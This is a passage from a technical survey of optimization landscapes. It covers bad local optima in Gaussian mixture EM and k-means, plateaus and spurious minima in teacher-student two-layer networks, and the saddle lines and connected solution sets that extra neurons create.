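These mixtures are worst cases, and the theorem doesn't give the failure rate for typical data. Jin and colleagues also prove that gradient EM, with a step size below 1 and the same random start, always converges to a critical point and has probability zero of converging to a strict saddle. They conclude that bad local maxima are the likely cause of the failures, contrary to the view that saddles are the main obstacle in high-dimensional problems. The result doesn't rule out convergence to non-strict saddles.

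### What all the bad optima look like

Chen and Xi (2020), in *Likelihood Landscape and Local Minima Structures of Gaussian Mixture Models*, show that every bad optimum resembles the one in Jin's example. They consider clusters of equal weight whose separation is large compared with their spread. The number of fitted centres can be smaller than, equal to or larger than the number of clusters. At any local optimum, each fitted centre does one of the following:

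- It covers several clusters by itself, from a position close to their average.
- It lies close to a single cluster, possibly together with other fitted centres.
- It accounts for almost none of the data.

No cluster belongs to more than one of these arrangements. With five fitted centres and four clusters, for example, one centre could lie midway between clusters 1 and 2, three could share cluster 3, and the last could fit cluster 4. So even a bad optimum includes some of the true centres, along with the averages of the others.

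Two fitted centres never share two clusters at a local optimum, and a version of the θ² calculation explains the simplest case. Suppose two fitted centres of equal weight coincide at μ in one dimension, and let w(x) be the share of point x that they account for together. Splitting them by ±δ changes L by

(δ²/2)·E[w(X)((X − μ)² − 1)]

to second order, which also follows from Chen and Xi's formula for the Hessian. So the split raises the likelihood if the data that the two centres account for have variance above 1. If the centres share two clusters at distance 2R from each other, this variance is about 1 + R², and the merged point is a strict saddle. If they share a single cluster, the variance is about 1, and there is essentially nothing to gain. The second centre is then useless where it is, but no local improvement moves it to where it's needed.

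The theorem requires a very large separation, which must grow at least as fast as the fifth power of the number of components. Chen and Xi suspect that some such condition is necessary, because heavily overlapping clusters might allow other kinds of optima. They prove a sharper result for three equally spaced clusters on a line and three fitted centres, where a single centre can cover two neighbouring clusters but not the two outer ones or all three. The centres' positions are then correct up to an error that shrinks exponentially with the squared separation. They could not rule out optima in which one centre covers two neighbours, another fits the remaining cluster and the last accounts for almost none of the data.

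### The same structure in k-means

K-means clustering looks for k centres that minimise the sum of squared distances from each data point to its nearest centre. Lloyd's algorithm, the usual method, assigns each point to its nearest centre and then moves each centre to the average of its points. Qian, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Structures of Spurious Local Minima in k-means*, explain that as the variance of the fitted Gaussians in a mixture shrinks to zero, each point comes to belong entirely to its nearest centre, and the negative log-likelihood, suitably rescaled, becomes the k-means objective.

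Their smallest example has three clusters spread evenly over intervals of radius r around −2, 0 and 2. If r < 0.4, centres at −2 − r/2, −2 + r/2 and 1 form a spurious minimum. The first two centres split the left interval, and the third covers the other two intervals. The border between the centres at −2 + r/2 and 1 is at −0.5 + r/4, which lies in the empty gap to the left of the middle interval exactly when r < 0.4. Moving the centres slightly therefore doesn't reassign any point of the middle interval. For r = 0.3, the average squared distance from a point to its nearest centre is about 0.69, compared with 0.03 at the correct solution.

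In k-means the two centres on the left separate, whereas in a Gaussian mixture they would stay together or nearly so. Splitting two coincident centres improves the fit if their data have a larger variance than the fitted Gaussians. In k-means the fitted variance is zero, so splitting helps for any cluster whose points are not all identical. Otherwise, Qian and colleagues find the same pattern as in mixtures. For well-separated clusters, every non-degenerate local minimum consists of single centres that cover several clusters and groups of centres that share one.

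High-dimensional noise can create far more spurious minima. In *An Observation on Lloyd's k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions*, Silva-Sánchez and Lederman (2025) identify high-noise, limited-data conditions under which almost every partition of the data into clusters is a fixed point of Lloyd's algorithm. *The Catastrophic Failure of The k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that this happens even with two clusters, a case in which EM for mixtures has no bad optima given unlimited data.

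This happens because each point pulls its own cluster's average towards itself. Suppose two clusters have 100 points each in 10,000 dimensions, with unit noise in every direction and true centres 8 apart. A single point in the wrong cluster has a squared distance of about 9,960 to that cluster's average, which includes the point itself, and about 10,100 to the correct cluster's average, so Lloyd's algorithm leaves it where it is. The 200 points can be divided into two equal halves in about 5 × 10⁵⁸ ways, and each division has only two labelings, so label symmetry accounts for almost none of these fixed points. Hartigan's algorithm can avoid this problem because it tests each move by recomputing both averages.

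### Using more components than clusters

The bad optima arise when some cluster has no fitted centre of its own. Extra centres make that less likely. If ten clusters are equally large, ten random data points include one from each cluster about once in 2,800 tries. Fifty random points miss at least one cluster at most about 5% of the time, by the same calculation as for random starts in tensor decomposition.

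Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures* to give the first proof that a form of EM finds the correct mixture from a random start when there are more than two clusters. If the m clusters have similar weights, about m log m fitted components are enough. The method alternates between choosing nearly optimal weights for the current centres, which is a convex problem, and taking a gradient step on the centres. Surplus components either join others at a true centre or end up with zero weight.

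The proof assumes that the variances are known and that the clusters are very far apart. In d dimensions with n fitted components, the true centres must be at least a large constant times √(dn) apart, whereas a typical data point is only about √d from its own centre. The numbers of steps and data points required are both polynomial in the size of the problem. To bring the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the fitted density is from the true one, below a small ε, the number of steps must be proportional to 1/√ε and the number of data points must grow like 1/ε². In simulations with five clusters, gradient EM failed with five components and succeeded with ten or fifteen.

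Extra components also change the geometry around the solutions. In the simplest case, a single true cluster, Chen and Xi prove that L has only one critical point, with all k fitted centres at the true one. Like the solution (1, 1) in the first section, this point has no reordered copies and is flat in the splitting directions. With two fitted components of equal weight, it is the merged point at θ = 0, where the likelihood falls by s²/2 for a shift but only by δ⁴/4 for a split.

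Under continuous-time gradient ascent, a small shift shrinks exponentially, while a small split δ shrinks so slowly that 1/δ² grows by only 1 per unit of time. Reducing the shift from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 5 units of time, but the same reduction in the split takes about 9,900. The loss δ⁴/4 falls like 1/t², the rate Zhou and colleagues prove for the last phase of training.

Wang, Charisopoulos and Fazel (2026), in *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures*, show that this slowness is avoidable. When several components share each cluster and their total weight matches the cluster's, the flat directions are exactly those that leave the weighted average of each group of centres unchanged. Their method takes several ordinary gradient steps, which quickly correct the averages, and then one long step of size

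(current loss − minimum loss) / |gradient|²

For a loss of δ⁴, one such step reduces δ to ¾δ, so eight long steps shrink the split tenfold, however small it already is. Wang, Charisopoulos and Fazel prove that the method converges nearly exponentially once training is close to a solution. If the weights of a group don't quite match its cluster, the method still reaches a KL divergence proportional to the square of the largest relative mismatch. Computing the long step requires knowing the minimum loss, which is zero for the KL divergence but unknown for the log-likelihood of a real sample.

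Restricting the positions of the centres can also remove the flatness. Assylbekov, Legg and Pak (2025), in *Learning Overspecified Gaussian Mixtures Exponentially Fast with the EM Algorithm*, place the fitted centres at the corners of a regular simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or their higher-dimensional equivalents). EM then converges exponentially fast in KL divergence if the weights satisfy a non-degeneracy condition. With two components, the centres are at δ and −δ, with weights p and 1 − p. Unless p = ½, separating the centres shifts the mean of the fitted mixture by (2p − 1)δ, which lowers the likelihood at second order. If the centres can move freely, a flat direction remains for any weights, because the centres can separate without changing their weighted average.

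Flatness affects accuracy as well as speed. *Overspecified Mixture Discriminant Analysis* (2025) reports that when two components are fitted to one cluster, the error in the centres shrinks as n^(−1/4) for equal weights and n^(−1/2) for unequal ones, where n is now the number of data points. It also extends the analysis to variances that EM has to learn. For equal weights and known variance, the sample variance again explains the slow rate. It exceeds the true value of 1 in about half of all samples, and the likelihood is then highest when each centre is roughly the square root of the excess away from the true one. With 10,000 points from a single Gaussian, the excess is typically around 0.01, so EM places the two centres about 0.1 on either side of the true one.

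## Two-layer networks with just enough neurons

Hidden neurons are interchangeable, like the components of a mixture. The resulting solutions are easy to count in a teacher-student setting, where one network learns to copy another. If both networks have k hidden neurons, the student has just enough to match the teacher exactly, and the loss is zero whenever each student neuron copies a different teacher neuron. That gives k! solutions, or 2ᵏ·k! if the activation is odd, like tanh, and the output weights are trainable.

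The student neurons can stay alike for a long time near a saddle, which delays training from reaching these solutions. They can also divide up the teacher's neurons badly, so that training settles in a spurious minimum instead.

### The plateau before neurons specialise

Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, analysed a student and a teacher with outputs

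Σᵢ g(Jᵢ·x) and Σₙ g(Bₙ·x)

where g(z) = erf(z/√2) is an S-shaped function much like tanh. All output weights are fixed at 1, so the sign flips are not available and there are k! solutions. The teacher's weight vectors Bₙ are perpendicular and have length 1. Each input consists of N independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, N is much larger than k, and training uses every example only once.

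The average loss then depends on the student's weights only through overlaps, which are the dot products Rᵢₙ = Jᵢ·Bₙ between student and teacher neurons and the dot products between pairs of student neurons. When N is large, these overlaps follow ordinary differential equations in a rescaled time α, the number of examples divided by N.

Early in training, all the student neurons turn towards the sum of the teacher's weight vectors, so every student neuron overlaps equally with every teacher neuron. If the learning rate η is small, they come close to a critical point at which

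Rᵢₙ = 1/√(k(2k − 1)) for all i and n

The loss stays almost constant there until the neurons specialise, meaning each student neuron starts to match a particular teacher neuron. For k = 3, the loss on this plateau is 0.0203, about 4% of the loss of a network that always outputs zero. By then, the student has learned most of what a single repeated neuron can express.

This critical point is a merged point, because all the student's weight vectors are equal. Calculating its Hessian directly gives (k − 1)² equal negative eigenvalues. Moving in the corresponding directions aligns different student neurons more closely with different teacher neurons. With ten neurons and 1,000 inputs, 81 of the 10,000 eigenvalues are negative, 1,000 are positive and 8,919 are zero. Most are zero because the merged student's errors average to zero over all inputs with the same value of J·x. Separating the student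 neurons lowers the loss at second order only if the separation distinguishes between teacher neurons.

### Escape with two neurons

With k = 2, both student neurons equal R(B₁ + B₂) on the plateau, where R = 1/√6 ≈ 0.41. Now add δ(B₁ − B₂) to one neuron and subtract it from the other. The overlaps become

| | Teacher neuron 1 | Teacher neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Student neuron 1 | R + δ | R − δ |
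| Student neuron 2 | R − δ | R + δ |

Swapping the student neurons changes the sign of δ but not the loss, so the loss contains only even powers of δ. Working out the first two terms gives

loss ≈ 0.0116 − 0.13δ²

Gradient descent therefore increases δ in proportion to its current size:

dδ/dα = λδ, with λ ≈ 0.066η

An initial difference δ₀ grows like δ₀e^(λα) and becomes large after a time of about

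ln(1/δ₀)/λ

Little of this growth shows in the loss, which has fallen by only 0.1% of its plateau value at δ = 0.01 and by about 11% at δ = 0.1.

Saad and Solla linearised their equations for any k and found a growth rate of η/τ, where

τ = (π/2k)·(2k − 1)^(1/2)·(2k + 1)^(3/2)

For k = 2 this gives τ ≈ 15.2, which agrees with the value of λ above. For large k, τ is close to 2πk.

If the student starts with random weights, its overlaps with the teacher are of order 1/√N, as for a random start in the tensor problem. Setting δ₀ = 1/√N gives an escape time of τ·ln N/(2η). This is only an estimate, since it ignores any change in δ before the student reaches the plateau. For η = 0.1 it gives:

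| Neurons k | Loss on the plateau | Negative eigenvalues | τ | Escape time α, N = 1,000 | Escape time α, N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.012 | 1 | 15.2 | 530 | 1,050 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 4 | 21.7 | 750 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 0.074 | 81 | 65.9 | 2,280 | 4,550 |

Multiplying the number of inputs N by a thousand only doubles α. But the number of examples is αN, so for two neurons it rises from about half a million to about a billion. Most of that increase comes from the factor N, and the saddle adds only a logarithmic factor.

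### Checking the logarithm

Other papers support this dependence on the starting point. Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021), in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, studied the same activation numerically and reported that the plateau length is "inversely proportional to the logarithm" of the variance of the initial overlaps. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, summarise the older literature in similar terms. Both groups presumably mean that the length is proportional to the logarithm of the inverse, ln(1/δ₀), as exponential growth implies. Taken literally, their wording would make the plateau shorter as the initial differences shrink.

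Saad and Solla drew the initial overlaps from between 0 and 10⁻¹², the typical size for N = 10²⁴ inputs, so their plots show longer plateaus than a random start would normally produce. With a million inputs, the formula predicts a plateau about a quarter as long.

The plateau also occurs with activations that aren't S-shaped. *On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques* (Straat and Biehl, 2019) reports one for two ReLU neurons, with all four overlaps at about 0.52. The escape direction, which has eigenvalue 0.24, again raises two overlaps and lowers the other two by the same amount.

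However, the two ReLU neurons do not coincide on this plateau. A direct calculation shows that if they did, the overlaps would be about 0.53 and the curvature would be negative even in directions perpendicular to both teacher neurons. The student neurons therefore separate in such a direction first. At the best point with equal overlaps, they are about 57 degrees apart, and the overlaps and escape rate match Straat and Biehl's values. This point still lies in a fixed subspace, because swapping the neurons and reflecting the direction that separates them leaves it unchanged.

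### What makes the plateau longer or shorter

When the learning rate η is small, the escape time is proportional to 1/η. Larger rates shorten the plateau but also raise it slightly, because noise from individual examples gives the student neurons extra components perpendicular to the teacher neurons.

Inoue, Park and Okada found in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* that gradient descent takes longer to break the symmetry and leave the plateau when the teacher's weight vectors are more correlated. In the two-neuron calculation, the escape takes about 6 times as long if the dot product of the teacher's two unit vectors is 0.9 instead of 0, and about 54 times as long if it is 0.99. Mixtures behave the same way, because the saddle between two clusters also flattens as the clusters get closer.

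Inoue and colleagues also found that natural gradient descent has no plateau when the learning rate is very low, no matter how correlated the teacher's neurons are. This method measures the size of a step by how much it changes the network's output, so it takes larger steps in parameter directions that barely affect the output.

Saad and Solla found that when the teacher's neurons have different strengths, the student neurons specialise one after another, in order of the strength of the teacher neurons they match. *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (2024) reports that the escape is still exponential when the inputs have unequal variances.

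The logarithm depends on keeping k fixed while N grows. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt let the two grow in proportion, with random teacher weights and output weights that are all equal and fixed. The student then first learns the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function, while each individual overlap stays of order 1/√N. They estimate that specialisation takes a number of examples of order

kʳ/(log k)^(r−2)

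where r is the lowest degree above two in the activation's expansion in Hermite polynomials. For tanh and erf, r = 3, and for ReLU, r = 4. So with a ReLU network as wide as its input, specialisation takes on the order of k⁴/(log k)² examples, compared with N·ln N when k is fixed.

A different kind of delay appears when the network trains on a fixed data set. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, 1998) uses statistical mechanics to study the typical result of noisy training. With too few examples, the neurons never specialise. Above a critical number of examples, they specialise gradually if there are two neurons and abruptly if there are three or more.

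### Spurious minima from six neurons

Saad and Solla's students match the teacher after the plateau, but ReLU students with more neurons often don't. Safran and Shamir (2017) proved in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that the loss has spurious minima for every k from 6 to 20. Their conditions are otherwise favourable, with perpendicular teacher vectors of length 1, output weights fixed at 1, no biases and unlimited Gaussian data.

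The proof starts from gradient descent. Safran and Shamir ran it until it stopped at some point w with a loss well above zero. They then used a computer to bound three quantities without rounding errors: the size ε of the gradient, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue λ and the size B of the third derivatives nearby. At distance t from w, the loss is at least

F(w) − εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6

If ε is small enough, this exceeds F(w) everywhere on some small sphere around w, so there must be a local minimum inside the sphere. In every case they checked, that minimum was less than 2 × 10⁻⁶ from w, too close for the loss to fall to zero.

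The result also holds with more inputs than neurons. In high dimension, it even holds for almost all teachers with random Gaussian weights, because their weight vectors are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length.

Safran and Shamir also ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each k:

| Neurons k | Runs that ended at a spurious minimum | Average loss there | Average smallest Hessian eigenvalue |
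|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.021 | 0.035 |
| 15 | 80.3% | 0.024 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 94.0% | 0.033 | 0.038 |

With fewer than six neurons, every run seemed to find the solution. One or two surplus neurons make spurious minima much rarer, as the next section describes. The losses at these minima are small compared with the loss of about 3.9 for a six-neuron network that always outputs zero. A student at a spurious minimum has therefore learned nearly everything, but further descent can't improve it.

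The minimum for k = 6 shows what has gone wrong. Number the teacher's neurons so that neuron i responds only to input i. The student's weights are then:

| | Input 1 | Own input | Each other input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student neuron 1 | −0.60 | (same as input 1) | 0.22 |
| Student neurons 2 to 6 | 0.31 | 0.99 | −0.05 |

Neurons 2 to 6 nearly match their teacher neurons. Neuron 1 should have a weight of 1 on input 1, but its weight vector points in almost the opposite direction. The network still fits the teacher fairly well because max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z), so a reversed ReLU neuron has its kink in the right place and is missing only a linear term. The other five neurons supply most of that term through positive weights on input 1. To reach the solution, neuron 1 would have to reverse direction while the others align fully with their teachers, and no small step in that direction lowers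 the loss.

### Symmetries that the minima keep

The 36 weights of the minimum above take only five different values. Yossi Arjevani and Michael Field based a classification on this kind of regularity. As in the tensor problem, the student's weights form a k × k matrix with a row for each neuron, and reordering its rows or its columns leaves the loss unchanged. The solution in which neuron i copies teacher neuron i is the identity matrix, which stays the same under any of the k! reorderings applied to both rows and columns. The spurious minimum above stays the same only under the 120 that reorder rows and columns 2 to 6.

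In *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Arjevani and Field (2021) describe this loss of symmetry as a general pattern in the minima they found. Liu states more exactly that the critical points found by stochastic gradient descent typically divide the neurons into two groups and stay symmetric under all reorderings within each group. In the six-neuron example, the groups have one and five members.

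The symmetry of a minimum also determines how many copies it has. There are 720 × 720 ways to reorder the six rows and six columns, and 120 of them leave the minimum unchanged, so it has 4,320 copies. The solution has only 720. But only three of Safran and Shamir's 1,000 runs ended at one of the 4,320 copies, so the number of copies is a poor guide to how likely training is to reach them.

When the neurons split into groups of one and k − 1, the matrix has five free values for every k, so the conditions for a critical point reduce to five equations. Arjevani and Field solved such equations with power series in k^(−1/2), and Arjevani and Vinograd later used the same approach for tensors.

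The symmetry also makes the Hessian tractable. Arjevani and Field (2020), in *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models*, proved that nearly all of its eigenvalues at these spurious minima stay small, while a number proportional to the input dimension d grow in proportion to k. The later paper adds that the small eigenvalues cluster around positive constants, and that the spectra at the solution and at several types of spurious minimum differ by only about d^(−1/2).

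The constants are easy to find at the solution, where most eigenvalues are close to ¼ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.09 or ¼ + 1/(2π) ≈ 0.41, and about k of them are near k/4 or larger. In a large network, the curvature at the end of a run is therefore a poor guide to whether the run has found the solution. At moderate sizes, the curvature still differs visibly. For k = 20, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.09 at the solution and averages 0.038 at the spurious minima.

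### How the minima appear as the network grows

Since k is just a number in the reduced equations, we can follow a family of critical points as k increases and track how its curvature changes. Arjevani and Field found widths at which a saddle turns into a local minimum because its last negative eigenvalues become positive. This is a bifurcation, a change in the number or type of critical points as a parameter varies.

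Safran and Shamir's figures fit this account. The smallest eigenvalue at their minima is 0.0047 for k = 6 and averages 0.014 for k = 7. A line through these two values reaches zero between k = 5 and k = 6, which is where the minima stop appearing as k decreases. The same kind of critical point could exist for k = 5, but as a saddle that gradient descent leaves.

The new minima arise along directions in which the changes to interchangeable parts add up to zero. Liu reports that Arjevani and Field used equivariant bifurcation theory, which studies bifurcations in symmetric systems, to rule out the possibility that the minima split off from the correct solution as it became unstable. The Hessian at the solution supports this. Its smallest eigenvalue is exactly ¼ − 1/(2π) for every k ≥ 3, so the solution never comes close to losing stability.

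### Easy and hard teachers

Perpendicular teacher vectors with equal output weights are a special case. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, compared three kinds of teacher:

- **Maximally dissimilar:** the weight vectors point in directions as different as possible, and half of the output weights are +1 and half are −1.
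- **Standard:** the weight vectors are random and the biases are zero, as in most theoretical work.
- **Minimally dissimilar:** the weight vectors all lie within 22.5 degrees of one direction, the output weights are all +1, and the biases are evenly spaced.

The students had as many neurons as their teachers and could change all their weights and biases. Each trained on 10,000 Gaussian data points with a numerical solver for gradient flow, followed by a second-order method, so that runs would converge instead of merely stalling. A run counted as a success if its loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸. For ReLU networks, the success rates among completed runs were:

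| Neurons | Inputs | Maximally dissimilar | Standard | Minimally dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| 4 | 2 | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| 8 | 2 | 50% | 27% | 8% |
| 4 | 4 | 81% | 74% | 54% |
| 4 | 8 | 82% | 79% | 63% |
| 4 | 16 | 73% | 63% | 48% |

More neurons make success less likely, and more inputs generally make it more likely. The drop at 16 inputs is hard to interpret because a third of those runs didn't finish in the time allowed. With 16 neurons and two inputs, only about a fifth of the runs finished, and success rates were between 1% and 10%. The standard teachers did best there, which was the only exception to the usual order among the ReLU results. Softplus and tanh networks gave broadly similar results.

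The experiments suggest that similar teacher neurons are harder to learn, even though the student could learn their common direction first and the differences later. In the plateau calculation, too, similar teacher neurons slow down specialisation. Sandbrink and colleagues suggest that random student neurons are more likely to start near different teacher neurons if the teacher neurons are spread out. For two teacher vectors in a plane at an angle θ, they show that the expected overlap under the better of the two pairings is proportional to sin(θ/2), which is largest when the vectors are opposite. In their experiments, the initial overlap predicted better than chance which runs would succeed, but not which would end in an interior minimum, one of two kinds of failure they distinguish.

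In the other kind, training pushes a neuron out of bounds, meaning that the kink where the ReLU switches on lies beyond all the data. The neuron is then either off for every data point and receives no gradient, or on for every data point and acts as a linear function. In an interior minimum, every kink stays within the data but the neurons are badly arranged. Minimally dissimilar teachers cause more out-of-bounds neurons, and maximally dissimilar ones cause more interior minima.

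Going out of bounds has little to do with permutation symmetry, since it happens even with a single neuron. When Sandbrink and colleagues gave a one-neuron student an output weight of the wrong sign, it never learned to match the teacher, whatever direction it started in.

### Two neurons with opposite signs

To isolate the interior minima, Sandbrink and colleagues studied two ReLU neurons without biases, with two inputs and unlimited Gaussian data. They assumed that the output weights adjust instantly to their best values. The loss then depends only on the directions of the two student neurons, so it can be plotted as a surface over two angles.

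No spurious minima appeared in the experiments when the teacher's output weights had the same sign. Runs from a grid of 100 starting points all reached the solution, at each of 16 angles between the teacher's neurons. When the signs were opposite, some runs got stuck at every angle tested. In those runs, both student neurons settled on the same teacher neuron and left the other unmatched. Letting the biases change slowly didn't free the stuck runs.

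The student neurons match that one teacher neuron only loosely. Evaluating the loss formula for perpendicular teacher neurons gives a minimum with the student neurons at about 34 and 74 degrees from the same teacher neuron, both turned away from the other teacher neuron. The loss there is about 0.18, compared with 0.34 for a network that always outputs zero. The two student neurons differ, so this isn't a merged point, and swapping them only produces a second copy of the same minimum.

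The contrast between same-sign and opposite-sign teachers doesn't carry over to ordinary training. With finite data and output weights that learn at the normal rate, students of same-sign teachers also often get stuck, and they succeed slightly less frequently than students of opposite-sign teachers. Sandbrink and colleagues attribute this to out-of-bounds neurons, which can't occur with unlimited Gaussian data. The contrast also doesn't extend to larger networks with fixed output weights, since Safran and Shamir's teachers have only positive output weights and still produce spurious minima with six or more neurons.

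Based on these results, Sandbrink and colleagues raised the learning rate of the output weights and lowered that of the hidden neurons' biases, so that an output weight could switch to the correct sign before its neuron went out of bounds. Success rates rose for all three kinds of teacher, mainly because fewer neurons went out of bounds. Replacing gradient flow with Adam, an optimiser that adapts each parameter's step size, didn't help.

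## Networks with more neurons than they need

Most networks have many more neurons than their task requires. The general argument assumes that solutions are isolated, but with extra neurons they no longer are, so there need not be a saddle between them. The extra neurons also add saddles, because every critical point of a smaller network reappears in the larger one as a line or plane of critical points.

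### Copying a neuron

Suppose a network with one hidden layer sits at a critical point, and one of its neurons has incoming weights w and outgoing weight a ≠ 0. We can replace that neuron with two copies that both have incoming weights w and have outgoing weights γa and (1 − γ)a. The copies' contributions add up to the original neuron's contribution, so the network computes the same function for every γ, including negative values and values above 1.

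The larger network is at a critical point too. If e(x) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at x, the gradients for a single neuron are

∂L/∂a = average of e(x)·σ(w·x)

∂L/∂w = a · average of e(x)·σ′(w·x)·x

Both averages were zero before the split and stay zero after it. The split only replaces the factor a with γa or (1 − γ)a. One critical point of the smaller network therefore becomes a line of critical points in the larger one, as Fukumizu and Amari (1999) proved in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*. The merged points of the earlier sections, where two neurons have identical weights, are the points with γ = ½.

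### Which points on the line are saddles

To lower the loss, training has to pull the copies apart. Move the first copy's incoming weights by (1 − γ)v and the second's by −γv. The first-order changes in the output cancel, and the second-order changes alter the loss by

½γ(1 − γ)·vᵀQv, where Q = a · average of e(x)·σ″(w·x)·xxᵀ

Suppose that the smaller network is at a minimum with positive curvature in every direction. Fukumizu and Amari proved that the eigenvalues of Q then settle the matter:

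- If they are all positive, the points with γ between 0 and 1 are local minima and the rest of the line consists of saddles.
- If they are all negative, the points with γ below 0 or above 1 are local minima and the rest are saddles.
- If Q has eigenvalues of both signs, every point on the line is a saddle.

In the first two cases, a network's parameters can move from a local minimum to a saddle without changing its function or loss. Fukumizu and Amari suggested that this causes plateaus. Training on one example at a time moves the parameters randomly along the stable part of the line, and they escape only when they reach the end of that part. Sato, Tsutsui and Fujiwara (2020) analysed the same kind of model and found that noise can make such a plateau much longer than under noise-free gradient descent.

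With one input and no bias, Q is a single number, and some part of the line is stable unless that number is zero. With more inputs, a stable part exists only if all of Q's eigenvalues have the same sign. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one to five hidden neurons on a function of two inputs until the runs converged. Without biases, 10% to 30% of runs ended on a stable part of a saddle line. Adding biases, which gives Q an extra row and column, removed almost all the stable parts.

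ReLU networks need separate treatment because σ″ is zero except at the kink. *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (2019) proves that a minimum of the smaller network stays a minimum if the added neuron is inactive on every data point, but becomes a saddle, under some further conditions, if the added neuron is a copy of an active one.

Neurons can be copied repeatedly and in any layer. *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proves that a deep network's landscape contains all the critical points of every narrower network, and *Embedding Principle in Depth for the Loss Landscape Analysis* (2022) extends this to shallower networks. The 2021 paper suggests that a wide network whose training has stalled may be close to a critical point of a much narrower one. The plateau in the previous section, where all the student's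 neurons coincide, is an example. With the cross-entropy loss, which is standard for classification, the weights often grow without bound, so the embedded points may be only approximately critical.

### Counting solutions and saddles

Şimşek and colleagues counted the critical points that copying produces. Let r* be the smallest number of neurons that can reach zero loss, and suppose that the solution with r* neurons is unique up to reordering. In a network with m > r* neurons, copying gives solutions in which each neuron is either a copy of a neuron in the r*-neuron solution or idle. An idle neuron belongs to a group with equal incoming weights whose outgoing weights sum to zero. The group may be a single neuron whose outgoing weight is zero.

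Each assignment of roles gives a flat set of solutions (an affine subspace). Copies of a neuron can split their total outgoing weight in any proportion, and an idle group can have any incoming weights.

A critical point of a network with r < r* neurons also gives flat pieces, but every neuron in the larger network must then be a copy of one of those r neurons. An idle neuron generally won't work because the gradient for its outgoing weight is the average of e(x)·σ(w·x), which need not be zero for arbitrary w while the fit is imperfect.

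The number of flat pieces from one such critical point is the number of ways to assign m neurons to r originals so that each original has at least one copy:

G(r, m) = Σ (−1)^(r−i)·C(r, i)·iᵐ, for i from 1 to r

The number of flat pieces of solutions also allows for u idle neurons:

T(r*, m) = G(r*, m) + Σ C(m, u)·G(r*, m − u)·B(u), for u from 1 to m − r*

Here B(u) is the Bell number from the general argument, which counts the ways to divide the idle neurons into groups.

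In the smallest case, a network of two neurons needs only one, so G(1, 2) = 1 and T(1, 2) = 1 + 2 = 3. Of these three pieces, one has both neurons as copies, one has the first neuron idle, and one has the second neuron idle. When a network of three neurons needs only two, G(2, 3) = 2³ − 2 = 6 and T(2, 3) = 6 + 3·2 = 12. A critical point of the one-neuron network adds G(1, 3) = 1 piece, where all three neurons coincide.

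For ten needed neurons, the formulas give the following counts if each smaller width has just one critical point up to reordering:

| Neurons m | Pieces of solutions | Pieces of other critical points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 million | 99 million | 27 |
| 11 | 240 million | 1.4 billion | 5.8 |
| 12 | 9.1 billion | 19 billion | 2.1 |
| 13 | 259 billion | 244 billion | 0.94 |
| 20 | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 5.0 × 10¹⁸ | 0.017 |

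The solutions overtake the other critical points at 13 neurons, or 1.3 times the needed width. This ratio rises as r* grows and, according to the formulas, is about 1.47 for very large r*. Şimşek and colleagues prove that, with a fixed surplus of neurons, pieces from critical points of width r* − k outnumber the solutions by a factor that grows like (r*)ᵏ. They also prove that this factor shrinks geometrically as m increases when the surplus is very large.

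The crossing is not a reliable threshold for successful training. Its position depends on how many critical points the smaller networks have, which nobody knows. The number of pieces is also a poor predictor of how often training reaches them, as the six-neuron minimum in the previous section showed.

Şimşek and colleagues trained student networks from 50 random starts to match a teacher with four neurons. Students with 45 neurons always reached zero loss, but students with five did so only sometimes. These results fit the counts, except that a failed five-neuron run they plot ended at a local minimum, which a surplus of saddles doesn't explain.

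### How a spare neuron joins the solutions

Swapping two neurons using a third is like swapping the contents of two glasses using an empty one. Suppose positions 1 and 2 hold the needed neurons A and B, and position 3 holds an idle neuron with no outgoing weight.

1. Change the incoming weights in position 3 to those of A. Nothing happens to the output, because the neuron is idle.
2. Shift A's outgoing weight gradually from position 1 to position 3. The two neurons are copies, so the output again stays the same. Position 1 is now idle.
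3. Move B from position 2 to position 1 in the same way.
4. Move A from position 3 to position 2.

The loss is zero throughout. Any reordering of neurons is a series of swaps, so one spare neuron connects all the solutions in its layer, and one per layer is enough for a deep network. In the table, the 3.6 million solutions at width 10 are isolated, but the 240 million flat pieces at width 11 form one connected set.

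Optima are therefore isolated only in networks with no spare neurons. In a wider network, the mountain-pass argument no longer guarantees a saddle. The saddles in the table exist because a narrower network can't fit the target, and permutation symmetry then multiplies them.

The connected set may not contain every solution. Şimşek and colleagues prove that it contains them all for unlimited data and certain smooth activations, but their condition excludes the ordinary sigmoid and softplus. Softplus neurons, for example, can cancel in additional ways because σ(z) − σ(−z) = z.

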